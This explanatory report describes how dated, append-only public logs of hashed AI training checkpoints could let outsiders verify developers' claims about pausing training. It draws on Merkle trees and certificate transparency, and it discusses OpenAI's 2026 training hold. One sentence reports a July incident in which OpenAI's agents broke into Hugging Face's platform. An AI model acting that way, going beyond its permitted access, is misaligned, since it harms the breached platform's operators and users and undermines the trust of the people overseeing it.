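# Public Append-Only Logs for Dating AI Training Checkpoints

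## What a dated public fingerprint of a model can prove

A public checkpoint log is a dated list of fingerprints of AI models. Developers periodically save the state of a large model during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. The developer can compute a hash of a checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and publish it in an append-only log, a public list that accepts new entries and in which anyone can detect a deletion or change. The checkpoint itself stays secret. If the developer later shows it to someone, that person can recompute the hash and look for it in the log. A match shows that the checkpoint existed by the date of the entry. The design draws on certificate transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that identify websites, and on trusted timestamping, in which an outside service certifies that a document existed at a given time.

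Suppose a developer announces on 1 June that it has paused training, then in September releases a model clearly better than anything it offered in the spring. When critics question the pause, the developer replies that it finished the model in May and spent the summer testing it. This may well be true, since months can pass between the end of training and a release. But the public would see the same release if the developer had trained through the summer, so outsiders need some other way to tell whether training had stopped.

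### The developer's own files

Dates on a developer's own servers are weak evidence for a verifier, the party that checks the developer's claims, because the developer can change them. The owner of a model file can set its modification date to any value with a one-line command. Training logs are ordinary text files that the developer can edit. Dates in the code history come from the clocks of the developer's own machines, and a digital signature made with the developer's own key can carry any date the developer chooses. Even an internal chain of hashes, each covering the one before it, has this weakness while the developer holds the only copy, because the developer can rebuild the whole chain with new dates.

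Other companies hold some evidence, such as cloud invoices and power bills, and many employees would have to keep quiet about an undisclosed training run. This evidence is useful, but bills mostly show whether machines were busy, and machines are also busy when they serve customers or run experiments.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, borrows an assumption from cryptography: the developer is a "covert adversary" that may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Records that only such a developer controls are weak evidence, because it can alter them without outsiders noticing.

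Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its finished model, a line of 64 characters, on 26 May in a place that it cannot edit afterwards. In September it gives a verifier the model file, and the verifier computes the same hash. The match shows that the file existed on 26 May, because the developer could not have produced it after the fact, even with control over every server in the company.

To check the fingerprint, a verifier needs the model file itself, which is among the most valuable things the developer owns, so the check will normally take place in private. The hashes match only if the files are identical. If the developer spent a week in August training the model to refuse more harmful requests, the September file will not match the May hash, and an honest developer will have to show the May checkpoint and account for the change.

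### Hashes and commitments

A checkpoint contains the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint used to resume training must also contain the optimizer state (quantities that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next) and the position in the training data. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, or 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, and changing one bit of the file gives a value with no visible relation to the old one. Since there are far more possible files than values, some files must share a hash. The security of the scheme lies in the difficulty of finding them, for which cryptographers have two definitions:

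- Second-preimage resistance: given a file x, nobody can feasibly find a different file x′ with H(x′) = H(x).
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files x and x′ with H(x) = H(x′).

Second-preimage resistance stops the developer from passing off its summer-trained model in September as the one it hashed in May. The May hash is public and fixed, so the new model would have to produce the same hash. The developer could generate endless variants of that model by altering unimportant digits of the weights, but each variant is only one more try, and matching an ideal 256-bit hash would take about 2^256 tries on average.

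Collision resistance matters because the developer chooses the file. A developer that could find collisions might prepare a weak model and a strong one in May, both with the same hash, and decide in September which to show. The date would be correct for either, but the hash would no longer identify a single model. Finding a collision by generic search takes about 2^128 tries, which is easier than finding a second preimage, but a machine that computed 10^21 hashes a second would still need roughly eleven billion years.

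Publishing a file's hash now and revealing the file later is a simple way to make a commitment, which is a published value that fixes some data without showing it. Showing the data to a verifier afterwards is called the opening. A commitment has to be binding, meaning that the developer cannot open it to two different things, and the hash function's collision resistance provides this. It should also be hiding, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the data. A bare hash hides the data only if nobody can guess it. Nobody will guess two terabytes of fresh weights, but a competitor can find a short item, such as the number of training steps, by hashing every plausible number and seeing which one matches. To prevent this, developers usually draw a long random value r, publish c = H(r, x) instead of H(x), where x is the data, and reveal r together with x at the opening. A developer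 that loses r can no longer open the commitment.

### Many checkpoints under one value

A training run produces many checkpoints, and a log may serve many developers. A Merkle tree lets one hash represent all the entries while keeping each one easy to check separately.

Say the developer commits to four checkpoints, on 5, 12, 19 and 26 May, with commitments c1 to c4. The finished model is the one behind c4. The log's operator first hashes each commitment into a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the two results:

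- L1 = H(0, c1), L2 = H(0, c2), L3 = H(0, c3), L4 = H(0, c4)
- N12 = H(1, L1, L2) and N34 = H(1, L3, L4)
- Root = H(1, N12, N34)

The 0 and 1 at the front are a precaution taken from Certificate Transparency. Without them, someone could present a pair of inner hashes as a logged item, and the hash check would still pass.

To show that the finished model is in the tree, the developer opens c4 and provides the inclusion path, which consists of two hashes, L3 and N12. The verifier computes L4 from c4, combines L3 with L4 to get N34, combines N12 with N34, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, c4 was among the entries when the operator computed the root. Forging a path for a missing entry would require a hash collision.

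The path grows very slowly with the size of the tree. For about a million entries, it contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The verifier learns nothing about the contents of the other three checkpoints. This helps protect trade secrets but limits scrutiny, since the developer chooses what to reveal.

All of this depends on a root that the developer could not replace and a date that it did not supply. The first requires consistency proofs, which let outsiders check that a growing log still contains its old entries. The second requires a timestamping service or an equivalent.

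### "Existed by"

Computing a file's hash requires the file, so a hash published on 26 May shows that the file existed by that date, but not how long before. The developer could have hashed a model from 2024 that morning, and the entry would look the same and be just as valid. This matters when a claim depends on the model being new, such as a developer's claim that a logged checkpoint is its most advanced model.

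The entry also does not establish where the logged data came from. The hash function H accepts any string of bytes, so a stolen model, a lightly altered copy of a public model and a file of random numbers all produce valid hashes. Each entry covers one file and contains no information about files the developer did not log.

A published hash can settle only claims that something existed by a date. In the June case, it can settle the claim "We finished this model in May." No log entry, however well dated, can establish "We have not trained since 1 June," because that is a claim that something did not happen. A developer could therefore fully prove its reply to the critics without proving that it paused.

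### Three false claims

A developer that broke its pause could lie about it in several ways, and a log is much better against some than against others.

The simplest lie is backdating, where a developer finishes a model in August but claims to have finished it in May. If the developer regularly logs its checkpoints, a verifier can ask for the May entry, and the developer cannot supply one that matches. If it has never logged anything, the missing entry means little, because an honest developer with no log could not produce one either. Developers have to publish a hash before anyone knows which model will be disputed, so proposals of this kind have them routinely publish one for every checkpoint that meets some rule, rather than a single hash at a time they choose.

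A subtler way to cheat is to fabricate the training record, meaning the data, settings, code and sequence of checkpoints said to have produced the model. Suppose the pause allowed small safety fixes. The developer says that its September model is the May checkpoint plus a few hours of such fixes, when in fact it went through two months of heavy training. Both checkpoints are real and correctly dated, but the account of how one became the other is false. Having the developer commit to the record at the time helps somewhat, because it then can't adjust its lie once it knows what the verifier will ask. (If the record is short, it might commit to several versions and later reveal whichever is convenient.) But a hash doesn't show whether the record is true. The verifier can test that by re-execution, which means running a stretch of the training again from its first checkpoint to see whether it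 arrives at the next. Shavit's proposal builds on the same idea. The developer keeps a transcript with the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, and the developer and verifier check that retraining from it would have led to the weights that the chips had recorded.

The third lie is to leave training out. The developer logs the May model truthfully, opens it on request and passes every test, while a second model trains all summer on machines the developer never mentions. Every entry in the log is true, so checking the log cannot reveal the omission. A variation is to log decoys, which are real and correctly dated checkpoints that give a false picture of which model is the developer's main one. Of the three lies, this one threatens a pause most directly, and better hashing would not help detect it. Shavit proposes looking beyond the log by accounting for the chips, inspecting a random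 sample of them, and showing which runs took place as part of the evidence that no forbidden run did. This is far more work than keeping a log, and he presents it as a design with open problems.

### OpenAI's hold of August 2026

The June case is invented, but developers now announce pauses of this sort. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning (RL), training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons: the July incident in which its agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold while smaller-scale training continued. Other research and work on customer products also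 continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the held run restarted on 28 August. Six days later, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as the product of its largest training run so far, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. This pause only partly resembles the June case, because OpenAI never claimed to have finished Astra beforehand and said openly that some Astra training was continuing.

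Outsiders could check little beyond what OpenAI announced, when it did so, and that Astra came out. TechSpot noted that the company had not said when the slowdown began; *Path to Astra* later placed the two-week slowdown after the Hugging Face incident but gave no calendar dates. The August post refers to a "planned" run and the September post to one that OpenAI "restarted", so readers cannot tell how far the run had got. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) called the announcement self-reported and quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, as telling The Verge that it is "always hard to tell from the outside if a lab is sincere about pausing". The pause that followed in September is also hard to verify. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it lasted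 11 days and ended on 1 October, but both figures come from OpenAI.

If OpenAI had published a hash of the held run's latest checkpoint on the first day of the hold, a verifier could later have confirmed that the checkpoint existed by that day. With the training record as well, the verifier could have tested whether the restarted run continued from that checkpoint. The hash would not have ruled out that someone kept training a copy during the hold.

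In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The access can include checkpoints, source code and training data, according to the company's statement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and METR is to examine relevant checkpoints from the largest RL run. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor who receives a checkpoint in December that is dated July must also rely on the developer's internal records for that date, unless a hash of the checkpoint was published in July. A search for frontier developers that publish hashes of their training checkpoints found none.

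## Turning a checkpoint into a log entry

Before logging its checkpoint of 26 May, the developer has to decide what to hash. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB, but the saved state also includes the optimizer state. In a common training set-up, this adds a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages used to update it, at four bytes each. Together with the two-byte weight, that makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB in total. No single machine holds all of it. Thousands of machines may each write their own slice, and the slices change whenever the developer rearranges the run. From these slices, the developer has to compute one 32-byte value that a verifier can recompute from the same checkpoint a year later.

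### From 14 terabytes to one value

A hash function works on bytes, so the developer and the verifier need the same rule for turning the model's numbers into bytes. The rule has to fix the order of the tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the model), the name, shape and number format of each one, and the order of the bytes within each number. It should leave out anything that varies between saves, such as the time or the name of the machine. The same weights in a different order give an unrelated hash, so *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) includes the ordering of the weights in the hash tree. The proposal, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, was written as a defence against attackers who slip manipulated data into training, but much of it also applies to a checkpoint log.

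A simpler option is to hash the files as they are stored on disk. But if the developer moves the model to a different number of machines, the files change, and only the original files will reproduce the hash. Most existing software does this anyway. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a release of an open-source library for signing AI models, can hash files and pieces of files but not yet individual tensors.

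The developer then cuts the bytes into shards, and each machine hashes the shards it holds. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the library's default shard size is 1 GB, which would mean 14,000 shards here. The developer combines the shard hashes in two Merkle trees, one for the weights and one for the optimizer state, so that it can later show a safety tester the weights without the optimizer state. The 14,000 shard hashes take up 448 KB. Much smaller pieces would waste storage. Berghoff's storage estimate treats each weight as a leaf, with 16 branches at each node. That was practical for the networks of about 134 million weights he considered, but for a trillion weights, the hashes alone would take up about 2 TB.

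Four more items describe how the run reached this checkpoint: the training data in the order of use, the code and settings, the random seeds, and the number of steps together with the checkpoint they started from. The developer hashes each of these as well. Some of them are easy to guess, so it mixes a random value, or salt, into each of the six hashes before joining them:

- x1 and x2 are the tree roots for the weights and the optimizer state, and x3 to x6 are the hashes of the four other items.
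- mi = H(ri, xi), with a separate salt ri for each item.
- R = the Merkle root of m1 to m6.

Each item needs its own salt because opening one item also gives the verifier hashes from elsewhere in the tree. If all six shared a salt, a verifier who had seen only the weights could use those hashes to test guesses about the settings. The developer can still keep just one secret per checkpoint and derive the six salts from it. BLAKE3, a fast hash function, has a key-derivation mode that can do this (O'Connor, Aumasson and colleagues, 2020).

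Finally, the developer places R in a short entry and signs the whole entry with its private key. The developer then cannot disown the entry unless it claims that someone stole the key, and nobody else can post entries in its name. The signature does not prove that the contents are true, since a developer can sign a false training record.

### What an entry has to fix

Each field addresses a dispute that might come up later. In the June case, the verifier might want to know any of the following.

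| Field | Contents | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Root over the weight shards | Is the model shown in September the one from May? |
| Optimizer state | Root over the remaining shards, plus the position in the data | Does training from this checkpoint really lead to the next one? |
| Data order | A hash of each training item, in order of use since the last entry | Did the "safety fixes" use only safety data? |
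| Code and settings | Program, library versions, learning rate, batch size, arrangement of machines | Did re-execution fail because of a lie or because of a different set-up? |
| Random seeds | Starting values for every random choice | Did the developer pick a seed afterwards to make the result fit? |
| Steps and starting point | Number of updates, and the checkpoint they began from | Was it a few hours of fixes or two months of training? |
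| Run identifier | A random label that stays the same for the whole run | Do these two checkpoints belong to one run? |
| Sequence number | A count of the run's entries | Has the developer opened all of the run's logged checkpoints? |
| Previous entry | Hash of the run's last entry | Did the developer log two different continuations of the run? |

The first six items sit under R and stay secret until the developer opens them. The other three are public in this design.

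If the log entry left out the optimizer state, a dishonest developer could fake a training history. The optimizer's running averages largely determine the size and direction of the next update, so a developer making them up in September could choose values that carry the May weights, in a single step, to almost any weights it liked. Re-execution would then seem to confirm the false history. The verifier might find the values odd but would have no committed ones to compare them with.

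Berghoff describes a lie about the step count that spot checks easily miss. The developer reports an ordinary number of steps between two committed checkpoints, when it ran many more and trained on a large amount of other data. This is the false "few hours of fixes" from the June case. The verifier can be sure of catching it only by re-executing the segment between those two checkpoints.

Berghoff's design would need one change to work as a running log. He attaches to each checkpoint the list of data used after it, and a single tree covers the whole run, including its total number of steps. The developer can therefore compute the root only after training ends, and a date on that root does not show when the earlier checkpoints existed. In a log that grows during training, each entry must instead record the data used since the previous entry. It should also record the order of that data. C2PA's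 *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of media files, warns that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the order alone.

The same guidance recommends that developers record the previous checkpoint and the training dataset for every intermediate checkpoint. It also allows them to record only the final model if they will never release the intermediate ones. That may be enough for a customer who wants to know where a model came from, but it would omit most of what a verifier needs to check a pause.

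An append-only log fixes the order of its entries, and the hash of the previous entry adds the developer's statement of which entry came before this one in the same run. If the developer trained two copies of the May model in different directions and logged both under one run, two entries would contain the same previous-entry hash. Anyone could then see the fork, but not if the developer left one of the copies out of the log.

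The entry for 26 May, the fourth in its run, might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
format      1
developer   9f41...c2   fingerprint of the signing key
run         7c2e...41   random label
sequence    4
previous    b81d...0e   hash of the 19 May entry
root        4fa9...d7   the salted root R
signature   e06b...93   covers all the lines above
```

This takes 185 bytes in compact binary form and a few hundred as text. It has no date field because the date has to come from an outside source.

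Anyone can answer simple questions using the public fields alone. For OpenAI's held run, an entry published before the hold with the run's identifier and a sequence number would have shown roughly how many checkpoints OpenAI had logged by then. That label would still have been OpenAI's own claim, and a verifier could have tested it only by opening the record.

### What the hashing costs

*openssl_dp-st*, a public benchmark result, gives 25.9 GB per second for SHA-256 on a 16-core AMD server processor, or about 1.6 GB per second per core. One core would therefore need about 2.4 hours to hash the whole 14 TB checkpoint. If 1,000 hosts each hash their own 14 GB, they finish in about nine seconds using one core per host, or little more than half a second using all 16. O'Connor and colleagues measured BLAKE3 at 0.55 processor cycles per byte on one thread, which at 3 GHz would cut the single-core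 time for the whole checkpoint to about 43 minutes.

These figures cover only the hashing. Reading the data and running the surrounding software take additional time. Sigstore has published timings that include some of this overhead, though from a single run of an early version of its tool. One of the models it signed, the open model Falcon-7B, takes up 14 GB, the same as one host's share in the example. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, signing it took 12.2 seconds, or 2.1 seconds when the tool hashed 1 GB shards in parallel. On a machine with two virtual processors, it took about two minutes either way.

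Even the slower figures are small compared with a week of training between checkpoints, and the published entry is about 75 billion times smaller than the data it commits to. The developer will spend far more on storing the 14 TB, which it must keep if it wants to open the entry later.

### Small changes, unrelated hashes

Hashes are awkward for AI models because any change to a file changes its hash, and developers often alter models in ways that hardly matter. For example, a weight of 0.1 has the bytes 3D CC CC CD in the usual 32-bit format. Rounding it to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, gives 3D CD, or roughly 0.1001. The converted model may behave almost exactly as before, but its hash has nothing in common with the old one. Swapping two tensors in the file also produces an entirely different hash.

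To save memory, developers routinely convert models to shorter number formats before serving them. So the model released in September could fail to match the May entry even if it had no further training. A developer that has logged its conversion program can account for the mismatch, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input. The developer reveals the May checkpoint to the verifier, who runs the conversion. The hash of the result should equal the hash of the released file.

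The verifier has no way to shortcut this by comparing the two hashes. If they differ, the files differ, but the cause could be a single rounded digit or a summer of training. (Other kinds of fingerprint do stay close when two models are close, and a verifier can use them once the developer has opened the record.)

The software also has to stay stable, since a verifier may need to recompute a hash years later. Some companies had put Sigstore's signing format into production while it was still experimental, and the first stable release then changed it. A patch restored support for checking the old signatures by copying the old version's behaviour, including its bugs. The same patch fixed a worse fault, in which the command-line tool could report a failed check as passed. For a checkpoint log, these problems are reasons to archive a specification for each format number and to have verifiers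 run their own software instead of the developer's.

### What competitors can still learn

The training data needs salting as much as the settings do. In Berghoff's design, which has no salts, a verifier who checks even part of the training receives a hash of every training item. Anyone with that list and a copy of a book could hash the book the same way and find out whether the developer had trained on it. Salting each item separately would prevent this. Without a salt on the weights, anyone with a leaked checkpoint could find its entry and learn when the developer had logged it.

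Salts do not hide the public fields. A competitor who watches the log can count the developer's runs, see when each one began, and notice when one stalls or ends, perhaps months before the product appears. If the developer saves checkpoints at fixed step intervals, shrinking gaps between entries suggest that the developer has added hardware.

The developer could hide most of this by moving the run identifier, the sequence number and the hash of the previous entry under R, publishing at the same hour every day, and filling quiet days with random values that look like real roots. The log would then look the same to outsiders whether or not the developer was training, and only a verifier with access to the openings could tell the difference. So a developer that wants the public to see its pause in the log probably has to let competitors see roughly when its runs stop. Even then, the number of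 entries is weak evidence of activity, since a developer can log the same checkpoint fifty times with fresh salts and every entry will look new.

### Existing tools

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, already handles much of the hashing and signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a separate signature file lists every file of a model with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The signer can use its own key, a certificate, or Sigstore's service, which issues a short-lived certificate tied to a login and records the signature in an append-only public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says the log is meant to let a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. A developer could sign and log checkpoints the same way, but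 OMS on its own does not require a public log, a run identifier or a link to the previous checkpoint.

Adoption so far centres on finished models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. It signs them just before publication, so the signatures show who released a model but not when training ended. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind OMS and now works at OpenAI, said in a July 2026 interview, OpenSSF's *Signing the Future*, that the model-sharing site Kaggle generates a signature at upload and checks it on its own servers. He described automatic checks in PyTorch and JAX, two widely used training frameworks, only as a future possibility. He also said that developers have their own reason to protect checkpoints, because interns have sabotaged other interns' training jobs by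 tampering with the checkpoints from which those jobs restarted.

An OMS file currently holds one claim, so a model that went through many stages could come with tens of signature files. The group wants version 2 to combine them. One proposal puts each signature on its own line, but Maruseac noted that someone could delete a line. Sequence numbers and hashes of previous entries would expose a gap in the middle of such a file, but not the removal of the last few lines, unless someone outside had a copy.

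*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards showing that a training record is true. It describes a prototype platform from Ghent University that runs the training itself and acts as a neutral observer. The developer submits a model, data and settings. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record of the job with its own key. The developer cannot easily invent a history, because it never writes the record. But the developer gives up a good deal of control, since the platform accepts only a few approved kinds of TensorFlow job and no custom code. A frontier developer would have to let an outsider run its training cluster, or at least a locked-down layer of it.

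AIBoMGen took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds to produce each job's record, while training took 13 to 231 seconds, so the overhead ranged from about 3% of training time for the shortest job to under 0.2% for the longest. The tests ran on one machine with a single consumer graphics card, so they are a poor guide to the overhead for a 14 TB checkpoint. AIBoMGen produces one record per finished job and none for intermediate checkpoints. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave for future work both linking the records into a chain and using Sigstore's public log.

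## How a public log is kept from rewriting its past

The developer has to publish its signed entry for 26 May somewhere it cannot edit afterwards. Its own website is unsuitable because the developer could replace the page in August. Someone else's server is better, but its operator might lose the entry, change it as a favour, or show the public one list and the verifier another. Operators of certificate logs have dealt with the same problem since 2013, with far more entries than AI developers are likely to produce.

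### DigiNotar

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site's name. Certificate authorities sign these statements. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so a break-in at one endangers every site.

On 28 August 2011, attackers used a false google.com certificate from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to intercept the connections of users in Iran. Ben Laurie of Google reports in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar had known about the breach since at least 19 July. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar did not have records of them all. The company went bankrupt on 20 September.

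DigiNotar's files were the main record of what it had signed, much as a developer's files are the main record of what it has trained. Two months after DigiNotar's bankruptcy, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) proposed that authorities publish every certificate in a log that anyone can audit. The aim was to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, to issue a certificate for a domain without its owner's knowledge. An authority can still sign a false certificate, but the domain's owner gets a chance to see it.

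### From submission to tree head

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, turned the proposal into a specification, usually known by its number, RFC 6962. An entry goes through four steps:

1. The certificate authority submits a certificate. The log's operator checks that it leads back to an authority on the log's accepted list, which keeps out spam.
2. The operator immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay.
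3. Within that period, the operator appends the certificate to the log's Merkle tree, along with any others that have arrived.
4. The operator signs a new tree head, which states the size of the tree, its root and the time.

The merge delay is conventionally 24 hours, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), an announcement from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that also runs logs. The designers settled for a promise because they did not want to delay issuing certificates. A log might promise to publish a certificate and then not do it, as the blog ImperialViolet (2012) points out. But the operator signs the promise, so if the merge delay passes and the operator cannot prove that the certificate is in the tree, anyone holding the promise has evidence of the breach.

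RFC 6962 also requires the operator to produce, on demand, a tree head no older than the merge delay. If nothing new has arrived, the operator signs the same root again with a fresh time. This rule would be useful in the June case. Suppose the developer had a log to itself and added nothing all summer. The operator would still sign a head every day, all of the same size, and could not later slip in a July entry without contradicting them. (The times come from the operator's own clock, so a verifier needs separate grounds for trusting them.)

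### An eight-entry log, checked by hand

Suppose the 26 May entry is the sixth in a small log that several developers share. That evening, the operator signs a tree head for the six entries. By mid-June, other developers have added two more, and the operator signs a new tree head for all eight.

Under RFC 6962, the operator hashes entries and pairs as in the earlier four-checkpoint example, with a 0 or a 1 byte in front. To handle a list of n entries, the operator splits it after the first k, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. It computes a root for each part and hashes the two together. Both six and eight entries split after the fourth:

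```
                root8
             /         \
         N1-4           N5-8
        /    \         /    \
      N12    N34     N56    N78
      / \    / \     / \    / \
     L1 L2  L3 L4   L5 L6  L7 L8

root6 = H(1, N1-4, N56)
root8 = H(1, N1-4, N5-8)
```

The splitting rule keeps complete blocks intact as the log grows. N1-4 is the same value in both trees, and so is N56.

In September, the developer wants to show that its entry, e6, is in the log. It hands over e6 and an inclusion proof of three hashes: L5, N78 and N1-4. The verifier then computes:

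- L6 = H(0, e6)
- N56 = H(1, L5, L6)
- N5-8 = H(1, N56, N78)
- H(1, N1-4, N5-8), which should equal root8.

The verifier needs the entry's position to know which hash goes on the left. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), the 2021 revision by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the procedure. For a full tree like this one, the verifier numbers the entries from zero and halves the entry's number at each level, ignoring any remainder. The supplied hash goes on the left if the number is odd and on the right if it is even. The sixth entry is number 5, so the first supplied hash, L5, goes on the left. Halving 5 gives 2, so N78 goes on the right. Halving 2 gives 1, so N1-4 goes on the left. A proof made for one position fails at any other, so the verifier also learns where the entry stands in the log's order.

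An inclusion proof does not rule out changes elsewhere in the log. For that, a verifier who saved root6 in May asks the operator for a consistency proof, which here consists of N56, N78 and N1-4. The verifier makes two calculations with them:

- H(1, N1-4, N56) should equal root6.
- H(1, N1-4, H(1, N56, N78)) should equal root8.

Both calculations use the same N1-4 and N56, which together cover all six old entries. Suppose the operator had replaced the third entry in early June. L3 would change, and so would N34, N1-4 and the new root. The original N1-4 would then work only in the first calculation, and the altered one only in the second. Only a hash collision would satisfy both. The same happens if the operator deletes an old entry or inserts a new one among the first six.

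An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level below the root, according to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*. A billion entries fit in 30 levels, so the proof takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof for a log of this size needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes, based on the formula in RFC 6962.

### Two histories at once

A consistency proof connects two tree heads that the same person holds. It cannot reveal that the operator is keeping two separate trees and showing them to different people, which is called a split view. In August, an operator working with the developer could prepare a second version of the log in which the sixth entry commits to the summer-trained model. The verifier would receive heads and proofs from this version while everyone else kept seeing the original, and each version would be consistent with itself.

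RFC 9162 says that a log can get around the checks in this way, so users have to treat each log "as a trusted third party". This is a serious limitation for a system meant to avoid blind trust, and it would matter even more in a dispute where the developer and the log's operator might be friends.

RFC 6962 proposed gossip, in which people who use the log share with each other the tree heads they have seen. Two conflicting signed heads for the same log prove that the operator cheated, and the operator cannot disown its signatures. But RFC 6962 left the method for a future document, and eight years later RFC 9162 still described such mechanisms as under development. Gossip among browsers is hard to arrange because there are so many of them, they need to decide about a certificate almost instantly, and asking about a particular certificate can reveal which site a person is visiting.

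None of this is much of an obstacle for checkpoints, because a verifier examining a pause has weeks rather than milliseconds and can ask a few outsiders which root they recorded for the log at size six.

Monitors, who follow a log continuously, are the outsiders most likely to notice if its past is rewritten. Under RFC 6962, a monitor downloads every entry, rebuilds the tree and compares its root with the one in the operator's signed tree head. Each time a new head appears, the monitor fetches the new entries and checks again. A monitor that does not store the whole log can use consistency proofs to check the older part. A monitor will notice any change to the version of the log it sees, but it cannot detect a different version prepared for someone else until the two of them compare heads.

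### Witnesses and collusion

Before a tree head reaches the verifier, a witness checks that it is consistent with the last head the witness signed for that log. The witness stores the size and root of that last head, which take 40 bytes. The log's operator sends it the new head with a consistency proof from the old one. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new head and replaces the stored size and root with the new ones. A verifier accepts only heads that enough witnesses have signed.

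The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the body that publishes internet standards, includes a similar role. It defines a "cosigner" as a service that signs views of a log to assert that the log is operating correctly. (The draft calls the state of a log a "checkpoint", which has nothing to do with a saved model.)

The number of witnesses that must cheat to support a split view depends on how many signatures the verifier requires. Suppose there are n witnesses and a head needs k signatures. Two conflicting heads need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses, a split view takes at least one dishonest witness if the threshold is three, and at least three if it is four. But the higher threshold makes the log less reliable, because no head can be accepted while two of the five witnesses are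 offline.

If the operator and enough witnesses collude, the verifier has little protection. In August, the conspirators can build a new history that contains a May entry for the model trained over the summer, sign its heads with May dates, and give it to a verifier who has never looked at the log before. Every hash and signature will be valid. An older head or copy of the log held by someone outside the conspiracy can expose them, and they cannot know who kept one. Comparing a single genuine head from May with the forged one would incriminate the operator and every witness that signed both.

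Even honest witnesses confirm only that no entry in the log has been changed or removed. They cannot tell from this whether an entry is true or whether the operator has refused to accept someone's entries.

### How certificate logs have failed

Aas reports several incidents in which important certificate logs broke their promises to add certificates within the maximum merge delay. Under RFC 6962, anyone holding such a promise can catch this by asking for an inclusion proof after the delay has passed. Browsers may then stop trusting the log, which disrupts everyone who relied on it. Let's Encrypt also lost a test log when its database reached a limit of 16 tebibytes (about 17.6 TB), and clients trying to download whole logs have repeatedly overloaded the servers.

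Monitors also raise alarms when a log disappears. In January 2026, the operator of a log called Tuscolo2025h2 took it offline before its formal retirement, which set off alarms. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) announced that the operator had made the log readable again to prevent false alerts.

These were failures of storage, timing and housekeeping, and none of them involved an operator falsifying old entries. A checkpoint log would run the same risks, and losing old entries would hurt it more than a certificate log, because certificates expire but a dispute over a pause might begin years after the entry. In June 2026, the certificate authority DigiCert was about to close some old logs when a user complained that its download limits were too low to copy them in time. In *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs*, Roos (2026) agreed to postpone closing those covering the second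 half of 2025 and raised the limit to five requests per second for each server. Volunteers have done some of the preservation work. In *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*, Boneff (2026) announced that Google would close its own copies of old logs because they were now available from the Internet Archive.

A developer that saves the inclusion proof, the signed tree head and the witnesses' signatures alongside the checkpoint can still prove inclusion after the log has gone. But proving that the log contained nothing else under the developer's name requires the full list of entries, so someone still has to keep it.

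### From databases to static files

The older logs were expensive to run. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013, and Aas puts the annual cloud bill for its logs at close to a million dollars. Each log covered six months of certificates and took up 7 to 10 TB in a database, which had to answer each request for a proof individually.

In 2023, the engineer Filippo Valsorda suggested a simpler design. The operator cuts the tree into tiles, which are files of 256 hashes or 256 entries each, and puts them on an ordinary web server. Full tiles never change, so any web cache can store them. A client downloads the few tiles it needs and assembles the proof itself. The design also removes the merge delay, because the operator holds each submission briefly and replies only after adding it to the tree in a batch.

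After a year's trial, McPherrin reported in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) that the design made it easier to run huge, reliable logs. Let's Encrypt stopped adding entries to its older logs in December 2025 and scheduled their shutdown for the end of February 2026. According to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, it now runs static logs in their place.

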